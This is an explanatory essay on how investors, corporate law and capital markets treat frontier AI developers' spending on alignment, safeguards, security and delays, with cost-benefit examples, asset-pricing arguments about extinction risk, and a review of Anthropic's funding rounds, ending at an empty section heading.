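# How investors and capital markets treat safety spending by frontier AI developers

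## What is safety spending, and which investors could influence it?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. For most of their history, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more on building and running their models than customers have paid them, and outside investors have covered the difference.

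Safety spending means the money, staff and computing power that a developer uses for alignment research, safeguards, testing and security, plus the revenue it gives up when it delays or restricts a product for safety reasons. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Investors rarely decide any of this spending directly, but they decide what they will pay for a share, on what terms they will lend, and sometimes who sits on the board. Executives who need their money have reason to care what they think of safety spending.

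### Four kinds of spending

Long-term alignment research aims at systems more capable than today's. Such systems would be more capable than the people supervising them, so one much-studied problem is how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model without reducing it to the supervisor's level. Researchers score a method by how much of the performance gap between the two it recovers. Individual projects can be cheap. The Next Web, in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, described an April 2026 project in which Anthropic gave an open-ended safety research problem to nine Claude agents (copies of the model that carry out long tasks on their own). The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings. After 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing, they had recovered 97% of the performance gap, against 23% for two human researchers who worked on the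 task for a week. The $18,000 excludes salaries and the cost of training Claude.

Safeguards on current products are a different kind of expense. They include filters that refuse dangerous requests, software that monitors for misuse, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express (2026). Anthropic keeps earning revenue from these customers while it investigates, then restricts or blocks them. Stricter enforcement therefore raises staff and computing costs and also reduces sales.

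Security spending keeps outsiders from stealing a model or breaking into the systems that run it. According to the same report, Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new, advanced model by more than a month while it improved its protections against theft. The engineering work was security spending, while the lost month belongs to the fourth kind, revenue given up through delay.

A purer case of delay came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI found that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test further. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, called the decision expensive because in every week that a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and take its customers, investors and best researchers. She put no figure on the loss, which would be hard to estimate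 because a delay isn't billed and its cost depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

Customers may well pay indirectly for the last three of these. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told *Fortune* that enterprises want models that are easily controlled and understood, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He was describing his own product, but the claim is plausible for safeguards, since a bank does not want a chatbot that leaks its records. Testing before release also gives a developer some protection against later costs. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a model's abilities may come to light only after release and force it to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Security protects the asset that the company sells access to, and a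 delay can prevent an incident that would have cost more than the delay.

Long-term alignment research has the weakest link to current sales, because it concerns systems that nobody sells yet and rivals can use any published results for free. It can still lead to sales eventually. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. This method began partly as alignment research and later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, but investors could not have counted on that beforehand.

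### How much developers spend

No frontier AI developer appears to publish how much money it budgets for safety. Reuters reviewed a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, and The Indian Express summarized the review in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Anthropic reported 2025 operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, but gave no figure for safety research. It told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for finite computing power, money and skilled researchers.

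In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's commentary on the public version of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal business. He may be right about the tone, but the lack of a separate budget line for safety is weaker evidence of downplaying, because companies seldom break out their research spending by purpose.

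The best official figure for safety spending is the share of computing power that goes to safety work. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of statistics that it proposes other developers also report. Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week, July 13 to July 20, went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research and development driven by AI systems. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on human expertise.

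One week at one company is a small sample, and the company chose the week and defined the categories. Long-term alignment research is also only one part of "safety work", so its share must be 6% or less.

Anthropic reported $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, which covers serving customers as well as research. If all of it had gone to research, and if the July week was typical, safety work would have used about $540 million of computing in those six months. The real figure must be much lower. Rule-breaking customers' 5% to 7% share of first-half revenue, which was $16.3 billion, comes to between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion. Not all of their violations concerned safety, and Anthropic did collect that money. Still, for an investor worried about the cost of safety, lost sales are probably a bigger concern than researchers' computing bills.

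Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how outsiders might check such a percentage. A company would log and classify each computing job, then publish the totals for an auditor to verify. They list the software that checks for misuse separately from research, which would at least stop a developer from passing off product safeguards as long-term work. They count a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even when it also makes them safer, though they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Under that rule, much of what developers call safety research would count as capabilities work. They also think that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported, although the two percentages are of different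 totals.

Independent estimates of safety spending have mostly counted staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column, likened investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports her count as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat objects that the count leaves "safety" undefined and combines an xAI team of two or three with some 200 people at OpenAI. Those figures leave about 170 people at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, which looks low for two companies with several safety teams each and suggests a narrow definition. Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time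 in August 2026, according to Mint, and staff lists don't show what those agents were working on.

A third approach counts publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post with public code, tests whether developers' published research matches their reputations for safety, which put Anthropic first and Google DeepMind and OpenAI some way behind. Its author describes it as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what one would like to know. That seems fair, because developers have good commercial reasons to publish safety work and keep capabilities work secret. Safety's share of papers could therefore be much higher than its share of effort.

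OpenAI's best-known figure is its 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to long-term alignment, but this doesn't show what it actually spent. Based on all this evidence, it seems reasonable to guess that the developers as a group devote a single-digit percentage of their research computing or staff to safety. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of that goes to long-term work.

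### Who finances the developers

Venture capital funds buy shares in private companies and hope to sell them at a large profit, usually within about ten years. Besides the price, they can negotiate terms such as a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, and first claim on the proceeds if someone buys the company. Sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of states, join the same funding rounds with more money and can often wait longer for a return. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority both hold shares in Anthropic. In principle, either kind of fund could invest only on the condition that the company do more safety work, or less.

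Strategic investors also do business with the developer. Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing capacity. Microsoft supplies Anthropic, distributes its models, buys from it and competes with it. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to The Indian Express's account of the public prospectus. Suppliers on that scale have influence even without votes, and Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Their interests can also conflict. A delay at Anthropic, for example, might help Google as a competitor but hurt it as a shareholder.

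Public shareholders can buy and sell shares at will, and they influence a company mainly through its share price, which affects how much it can raise by selling new shares and how much its employees' stock is worth. They can also vote, but this matters only where their shares carry enough votes. At Anthropic, for example, a special founders' share will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Alphabet's public shareholders finance Google DeepMind, but a decision about one unit's safety work may barely affect the share price of so large a company. ESG funds, which use environmental, social and governance criteria to choose holdings, are a small subset of public shareholders. They can refuse to hold a company's shares, press its managers in private or back shareholder resolutions.

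Lenders are owed interest and principal but get no share of the gains if a company does well, so they may favor caution. They also want the borrower to have steady revenue, which a long delay interrupts. Their loans include covenants, which are contract terms that restrict what a borrower may do or let the lender demand early repayment.

The remaining investors are wealthy individuals who invest partly because they worry about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on catastrophic risks, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Investors like him may accept a lower return for a safer company. They have the most influence in early rounds, when a few tens of millions of dollars is a large share of the total.

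All of these investors can also refuse to invest, but a refusal has little effect on a company if another fund will pay the same price. Anthropic seems hard to pressure this way in late 2026. Mowshowitz estimates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. But it also has computing agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a *New York Times* tally cited by The Indian Express, though some of these are conditional. With commitments that large, Anthropic will want investors to think well of it for years.

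### What a public benefit corporation owes its shareholders

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may spend money on good causes, but courts expect them to be able to connect it to eventual value for stockholders. Long-term alignment research would be awkward to justify under that rule. Anthropic is instead a public benefit corporation, a form Delaware introduced in 2013, and OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025.

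Directors of such a company must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit written into its charter, according to Anthropic's prospectus (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Anthropic's stated public benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

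The statute assigns no weights to the three considerations. Directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and do not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. This test is forgiving enough that a board could probably pass it whether it put 30% or 1% of its computing power into alignment research.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Others whose interests the directors must weigh cannot, because the statute says that directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. The stockholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion. If it lists at $2 trillion, the threshold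 will be $2 million, or one millionth of the company.

Such a suit could come from a shareholder who thinks the board neglects safety or from one who thinks it wastes profits on safety. Either would be hard to win. The corporate form mostly gives directors discretion. It protects a board that wants to spend on safety from the complaint that it should have maximized profit, but does little to make a reluctant board spend. The law also requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but not to state a safety budget.

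### Reward, tolerate, penalize

Investors reward safety spending if it raises the company's valuation or improves its financing terms, tolerate it if it changes neither, and penalize it if it makes either worse. These effects are relative to how the same company would have fared without the spending, which cannot be observed.

A high valuation does not show whether investors reward or penalize safety work. Suppose they value a developer at $900 billion. If they would have valued the same company at $1 trillion without its safety work, that work lowered its valuation by $100 billion. If they would have valued it at only $800 billion, the work raised its valuation by $100 billion. An observer sees $900 billion in either case. Anthropic's valuation rose while its revenue grew from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later, and growth like that could raise a valuation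 whatever investors thought of alignment research.

A reward from investors does not necessarily show that they value every kind of safety spending. If safeguards win over cautious corporate customers, investors will pay more because of the extra sales. That counts as a reward under the definition, but it would not show that they would pay for research on systems that do not exist yet. Investor support may also lead to safety spending rather than result from it, since a company that investors already favor can afford more safety work than one that is short of cash.

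Better evidence comes from cases where one thing changes and the rest stays roughly the same, such as a share price moving in the days after an unexpected delay, an investor demanding a particular clause, or a fund withdrawing and giving its reasons. Even then, tolerance is the hardest of the three to establish, because an investor who accepts a safety budget behaves much like one who doesn't know how big it is, and developers have so far told investors very little about what they spend.

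## When would a profit-seeking investor want a company to fund long-term alignment?

Even investors who knew exactly what a developer spent on safety would have to decide whether the spending was worth it. The simplest approach is to treat alignment research like fire prevention at a factory. An investor gains from it if

fall in the probability of a loss × value at stake > cost

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering an alignment program that would cost $10 billion, including profits lost to delay. If the program cuts the chance of ruin by 2 percentage points, shareholders gain 2% of $1 trillion in expected value, or $20 billion, which is twice the cost. Any cut of more than 1 percentage point would be worth more to shareholders than the program costs.

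Now suppose that several companies are building similar systems and that a disaster at any of them would ruin them all, perhaps because governments would shut the industry down. The program makes only one company's systems safer, so that company's chance of ruin falls by only 0.4 percentage points. Its shareholders gain $4 billion and pay $10 billion, so the same research now leaves them $6 billion worse off.

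The program would again be worth having for a universal owner, an investor so diversified that it bears the harm one of its holdings does to the others, such as a large pension fund. If the disaster would also wipe $2,000 billion off the owner's other holdings, cutting its probability by 0.4 percentage points would be worth another $8 billion, bringing the total gain to $12 billion.

These totals assume the universal owner owns every company outright, but the result is the same for a fund that owns 1% of the developer and 1% of the other companies. It pays $100 million and gains $120 million. A venture fund with 1% of the developer and nothing else pays the same $100 million and gains $40 million. With these numbers, an investor wants the program only if its percentage stake in the other companies is at least three quarters of its stake in the developer. An index fund that holds the whole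 market comes close to meeting that condition, but founders, employees and early backers don't.

A universal owner may also lose less from a delay than the company does. If $6 billion of the $10 billion is profit that moves to rivals, an investor who owns the same share of the rivals gets it back. But universal owners also own companies that use AI, and a delay postpones those companies' gains. In the example, the universal owner comes out only $2 billion ahead before counting this loss, so it would be worse off if the postponement cost it more than that.

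Some shareholder proposals on AI rest on this argument, but it has a legal complication. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) explains that managers who serve diversified owners may avoid some coordination failures between companies, but may also exploit the companies' joint monopoly power without ever making an agreement. AI developers that all slowed down to please the same shareholders could look a lot like a cartel.

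The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how much alignment spending would reduce the chance of ruin. A $10 billion program might cut it by 2 percentage points or by 0.02, and there is no record of past AI disasters from which to estimate the effect. Investors can therefore pick a number that supports whatever view of the program they already hold.

### Benefits to rivals and losses to the public

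Sharing alignment research with rivals gives away an advantage if the danger is a disaster confined to one company, but a developer should want rivals to copy its methods if the danger is industry-wide. If every developer adopted them and the chance of ruin fell by the full 2 points, the company that paid for the research would again gain $20 billion.

But the other developers would also gain from the research without paying for it, so every developer would prefer that someone else fund it. If they all wait for each other, nobody funds a program that would have been profitable for any of them.

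Limited liability also reduces how much shareholders gain from preventing a disaster. They can lose their investment, but the company's victims can't make them pay more. Suppose an AI disaster would do $5 trillion of damage to the public. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most about a fifth of that before going bankrupt, and the victims would bear the rest. Cutting the probability of the disaster by 0.4 percentage points would be worth $20 billion to society, but only $4 billion of that would go to the shareholders. They would therefore turn down a $10 billion program that achieved this cut, even though its benefit to society would be twice its cost.

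Limited liability can also make reckless projects attractive to shareholders. A hurried release might have a 98% chance of adding $50 billion to the company's value and a 2% chance of causing the $5,000 billion disaster. Shareholders would gain $29 billion on average, because the most they can lose is the company. Including the damage to the public, the release would lose $51 billion on average. Even patient, well-informed investors have this incentive, and requiring companies to pay for the harm they cause doesn't solve the problem if they can't afford to.

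### Short horizons, races and reputation

Long-term alignment research may take longer to pay off than a venture fund is willing to wait. Suppose the 2-point reduction in risk is spread evenly over 20 years and a fund will sell its shares after five. The fund is exposed to only a quarter of the risk, so the program seems to be worth $5 billion to such shareholders, half its cost.

That calculation leaves out the effect of safety research on the sale price. Whoever buys the shares in year five takes on the other 15 years of risk, and should pay more for a company that is less likely to be ruined. If buyers understood the research perfectly, the fund would collect the remaining $15 billion when it sold. A short horizon therefore discourages safety spending only to the extent that later buyers can't tell good safety work from bad. Buyers probably often can't, because developers disclose so little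 about that work.

Patient investors care about timing too. An investor who wants a 10% annual return would pay only about $3 billion today for a benefit worth $20 billion in 20 years. This gives investors a reason to prefer research that might prevent a disaster in the next few years, which is when many people in AI expect very capable systems.

A race between developers weakens the investor's case for delaying a system to work on safety. The delay costs more because customers leave for a rival, and it prevents less harm because the rival may build the same dangerous system anyway. If the rival is more careless, falling behind it could increase the risk. Hart and Zingales describe this dilemma with two companies that sell the same product. If one adopts a cleaner but more expensive technology, it loses the market to the dirty one, and total damage may be larger than if both had been dirty.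 They leave open whether it is acceptable to do something harmful because others would do it anyway.

The incentives in their model do not always discourage good behavior. With many small competitors, low prices reduce the profits from the dirty technology, so shareholders give up less by choosing the clean one. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and very large potential profits, so it looks much more like the model's case of two competing companies.

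Safety spending may also raise a company's value by improving its reputation. Investors cannot easily see whether a developer understands and controls its own models. If careful testing is easier for a competent developer than for a sloppy one, doing it well is evidence of competence. In the example, a 1% increase in the company's valuation would cover the $10 billion, even if the research never prevented a disaster.

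This gives a developer a reason to do safety work that investors can see. Published evaluations and well-known researchers probably impress them more than an obscure project that might matter in ten years. Share price reactions to delays are also hard to interpret, because a company that postpones a release may be unusually careful or may have lost control of its model.

### Why extinction barely shows in one company's price

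In all these examples, investors survive the disaster and still care about money. The rule gives odd results for alignment research that aims to prevent human extinction. Suppose a frontier developer and a railway are each expected to pay their investors $100 in ten years. If investors come to believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before then, both companies lose 10% of their value and are still worth the same as each other. If the developer's research then cuts the risk to 9%, both rise by about 1.1%, so the railway's shareholders gain as much as the developer's shareholders, who paid for the research.

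Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give the general version. The price of an asset is the expected value of M × Y, where Y is what the asset pays and M is the weight that investors give to money in each possible future. After extinction nobody wants money, so M is zero. For two assets that pay on the same date,

price of asset 1 / price of asset 2 = E[M × Y₁ | M > 0] / E[M × Y₂ | M > 0]

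where E means the expected value and the condition M > 0 restricts it to futures in which money still matters. The probability of reaching such a future multiplies both prices, so it cancels out.

Extinction risk reduces the value of two investments by the same proportion only when their payments fall on the same dates. At a constant extinction risk of 1% a year, a payment due in five years loses about 5% of its value and one due in 30 years loses about 26%. A developer whose profits lie mostly in the distant future should therefore lose a somewhat larger share of its value than a railway that pays steady dividends. That difference would be very hard to detect among the other things that move share prices.

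Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better place to look. A depression or an ordinary war hurts shares more than safe bonds, so it affects their relative prices. Extinction sets the return on both to −100%. It also gives people less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate to persuade them. In the simplest model,

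r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (including the chance of not being alive to spend the money), g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is people's willingness to move consumption between years. With σ equal to 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% implies an interest rate of 2%, while an AI boom with growth of 30% implies 31%. Adding a 1% annual risk of extinction raises the rate by about a point.

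Interest rates rise whether investors expect enormous wealth or death, so it's impossible to tell from the rate alone which one they expect. Share prices are no easier to interpret, according to Chow and colleagues. AI could raise profits if it goes well, but it would also raise the interest rate that investors use to discount them. Governments might seize the profits, and the winning developer might not be publicly traded.

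In their original blog post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Andrews and Farboodi measured how US government bond yields moved around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. They compared the changes with those around randomly chosen dates, and used a public forecasting site to sort the releases into good and bad news about the pace of AI progress. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around the 17 releases that the site's forecasters took as good news. Yields should have risen if good news made investors expect either faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

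In the simplest model, this would mean that each release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some mix of the two. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the annual probability of an extreme outcome would fall by almost 3 points. It would be strange if investors had found each new model that reassuring, and Andrews and Farboodi think the model's assumptions are implausible. They also applied the canceling trick above and found that the relative price of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds that pay on the same date moved too, so a change in the chance of extinction can't be the whole explanation.

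Bond yields could have several other explanations. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI speeds up growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may move wealth toward people who own risky assets and leave those who buy safe bonds worse off. Rich households might also save more of their gains, or faster growth might make government debt safer. Because there are so many possible explanations, bond yields are weak evidence about whether investors take extinction seriously, and no evidence about whether they would pay a particular company to prevent it.

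### What society should be willing to spend

Economists can estimate what preventing extinction is worth to the people who would die. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US government agencies value a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

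The amount worth spending also depends on how much risk the money removes. As a quick estimate, Jones multiplies three numbers to get the ratio of safety spending to consumption:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 0.01 means that spending 1% more would cut the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The 1% is the risk of extinction, and 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. He considers all three estimates cautious.

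The best level of spending is higher in his full model. Its baseline assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is halved, the best level of spending falls to 8.3%. These figures give no weight to future generations. Giving modest weight to one future generation raises baseline spending to 29.5%.

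Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. The 65% is not the probability that society ought to spend that much, because Jones chose the ranges for these assumptions and has no data on how well safety spending works. If safety spending were five times less effective than in his baseline, the best amount would be zero.

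Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society invests far too little in AI safety and alignment, even under conservative assumptions. Shulman and Thornley argue in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending to reduce catastrophic risks, even without special concern for the distant future.

One percent of US output is about $290 billion a year. By a generous estimate, Anthropic used $540 million of computing for safety work in the first half of 2026. This gap of several hundredfold is hard to explain just by society's other ways of reducing risk, such as regulation, defenses against engineered viruses and slower development, or by possible limits on how much money alignment researchers could spend usefully.

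The difference between private and public gains could explain much of it. Suppose a $10 billion program cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth $1,000 to each American and about $340 billion to all of them. Under the valuation rule, the owners of a $1,000 billion company would gain only $0.1 billion, so they should refuse to fund the program. Jones notes that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities", or effects on people who have no part in the decision. He asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

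### Should companies do more than the rule recommends?

Shareholders are among the people who would die. Each American shareholder would personally gain $1,000 from the program, on top of any gain as an investor. Whether executives should consider this personal gain is part of a much older debate about the purpose of companies.

In a 1970 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives work for the shareholders and should run the business as the shareholders wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. On this view, shareholders who care about other things can spend their own money on them, so a developer that cares about alignment should pay out its profits and let shareholders donate to alignment research if they want to.

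Hart and Zingales agree that executives should serve the shareholders, but they think shareholders want more than money. Someone who would personally spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want a company they own to do the same. Donations are a good substitute only if shareholders can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. In one of their examples, a shop sells high-capacity ammunition magazines, and a shareholder who worries about mass shootings would do better to stop the sales than to donate the profits to gun control.

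Donors could easily fund some of frontier developers' safety work elsewhere, but not all of it. Shareholders cannot use their dividends to delay the release of a dangerous model or secure it against theft. Friedman's argument is strongest for work that an independent group can do, such as theoretical alignment research or studies of models that anyone can download. It is weaker where researchers need a developer's unreleased models or enormous amounts of its computing power. Long-term alignment research includes both kinds of work, so it may be easier to leave to donors than other safety spending is.

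In the model of Hart and Zingales, each shareholder gives some weight, λ, to harm suffered by other people. A λ of zero means caring only about profit, and a λ of one means caring as much about outsiders' losses as about one's own. A shareholder votes for the cleaner policy if

λ > profit given up / harm avoided

In the example with rivals, the alignment program leaves shareholders $6 billion worse off and prevents $8 billion in losses to other assets. If outsiders own those assets, a shareholder votes for the program only if λ is more than 0.75. If the program prevented $100 billion in harm, λ would only have to be more than 0.06, so even rather selfish shareholders should vote for safety when the potential harm is very large.

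Shareholders willing to fund the alignment program might still sell to someone who isn't. The company in the example is worth $994 billion with the program and $1,000 billion without it. A bidder who cared only about money could offer $997 billion, cancel the program and make $3 billion. Each small shareholder would accept, knowing that a single decision to sell is very unlikely to change the result. A safety-minded bidder who bought the company without the program for $1,000 billion and then started the program would lose $6 billion. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift".

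Changes in US takeover law have made the threat of hostile takeovers less serious. A hostile bid for a developer worth a trillion dollars is also hard to imagine, especially where the founders control the votes. But these developers keep needing new money, and an investor who cares only about profit can offer more for a stake in a company that promises to spend less on safety.

Hart and Zingales favor protecting shareholders' wishes by letting them vote on company policy. They doubt that benefit corporations will protect those wishes, since a broad mission statement is hard to enforce in court. Voting also addresses an objection from Friedman's followers that executives could use ethics as cover for their own interests or pet projects. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* explains that shareholders who care only about money could vote such projects down.

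Friedman's followers also say that governments should deal with harm to outsiders so that companies can concentrate on profit. That would suit alignment well if governments knew what to require, but Hart and Zingales have little confidence in the political process. Their own proposal faces a harder problem because shareholders may want different things. One may think AI could kill everyone while another thinks the idea is absurd, and no policy will satisfy both. In a passage quoted by ProMarket, Hart and Zingales concede that market value could be the best workable goal if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, but they want evidence before accepting this.

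Even a perfect vote would count only the wishes of people who own shares. Everybody else would have to rely on the shareholders' λ.

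## Did Anthropic's private investors pay for safety?

Anthropic's first investors probably had an unusually high λ. Jaan Tallinn led the Series A, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose philanthropy has long supported AI safety research; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit; and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Anthropic had nothing to sell at the time. It planned to spend the money on making large AI systems more reliable and easier to interpret, and expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term" (Anthropic, 2021).

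Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to AI safety causes, led Anthropic's $580 million Series B in April 2022. Two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did Tallinn. Anthropic, which had about 40 employees at the time, said the money would pay for infrastructure to study and improve the safety of large models.

Of Anthropic's investors, these are the most likely to have paid directly for safety. They financed a company with no product whose stated purpose was safety research, and a fund that needed its money back within ten years might well have refused. But neither announcement gives a valuation or an investor's reasons for investing. The founders had worked on GPT-3, the best-known language model of its day, so someone who only wanted a stake in the next OpenAI could have made the same investment.

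The first two rounds supplied $704 million, or about 0.5% of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic has raised in total. FTX, which held much of the Series B stake, collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy estate sold a holding of roughly 8% to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by Augment, a marketplace for private shares. The estate had to raise cash for creditors, so what Bankman-Fried had wanted from Anthropic no longer mattered.

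### Suppliers and large funds

Anthropic's main private rounds are below. A revenue run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | Revenue run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Series A | $124 million | Not announced | Jaan Tallinn | No product |
| April 2022 | Series B | $580 million | Not announced | Sam Bankman-Fried | No product |
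| May 2023 | Series C | $450 million | Not announced | Spark Capital | Not announced |
| March 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | About $1 billion |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ | Over $5 billion |
| November 2025 | Strategic investment | Up to $15 billion | About $350 billion | Microsoft, Nvidia | Not announced |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | $14 billion |
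| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | $47 billion |

Amazon and Google began investing in 2023, mostly through separate agreements. Amazon has since committed up to $33 billion, according to Augment, though some of that depends on milestones. In November 2025 Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

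A 17% profit margin on that contract would repay Microsoft's entire investment even if its Anthropic shares became worthless. An investor in that position has little need to form a view on alignment research. Anthropic's shares have also risen in value. Augment cites a *Fortune* report that about half of the recent AI profit gains at Amazon and Google came from marking up their Anthropic stakes.

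By 2026 investment funds were leading the rounds. GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund, and Coatue, a US investment firm, led the Series G. The co-leads included Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, and the venture arm of the hedge fund D. E. Shaw, according to Anthropic (2026). The Series H added large mutual fund managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, and big cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of its $65 billion.

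Some investors with a background in safety still took part in the Series H, including Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund founded by a former OpenAI alignment researcher. But the round was more than 500 times the size of the Series A, and safety-minded donors could not have come close to funding it.

### What the lead investors said

Anthropic's (2026) Series H announcement included a statement from each of the four lead investors. All four statements discuss business customers or commercial growth, and none uses the word "safety". Brad Gerstner of Altimeter said Anthropic's momentum put it in a position to "capture the enormous opportunity ahead". Marc Stad of Dragoneer wrote about how important intelligence is becoming to businesses, and Alfred Lin of Sequoia wrote about companies using Claude for complex work.

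Neil Mehta of Greenoaks came closest to mentioning safety. He said a company's "culture, mission, and commercial momentum" had rarely "reinforced each other so completely", and that Anthropic's researchers work with great clarity of purpose because they believe in what they are doing. If he is right, investors who don't care about safety might still pay for a safety mission because it helps the company recruit.

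The count is therefore four for growth, one for mission and none for safety. This is weak evidence of what the investors privately thought. Companies usually edit or at least approve the statements in their press releases, and Anthropic, which was days away from filing confidentially for a stock market listing, may have preferred statements that would appeal to ordinary fund managers. Anthropic put safety and interpretability research first among the uses of the new money, whereas in February it had listed frontier research, product development and infrastructure. The difference probably reflects the drafting more than any change in the budget.

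GIC (2026) similarly headlined its announcement of the Series G with Anthropic's "Continued Growth as an Enterprise AI Leader". A sovereign fund has to explain its investments to its country's government and citizens, and revenue from large companies is easy to explain.

### The control that investors gave up

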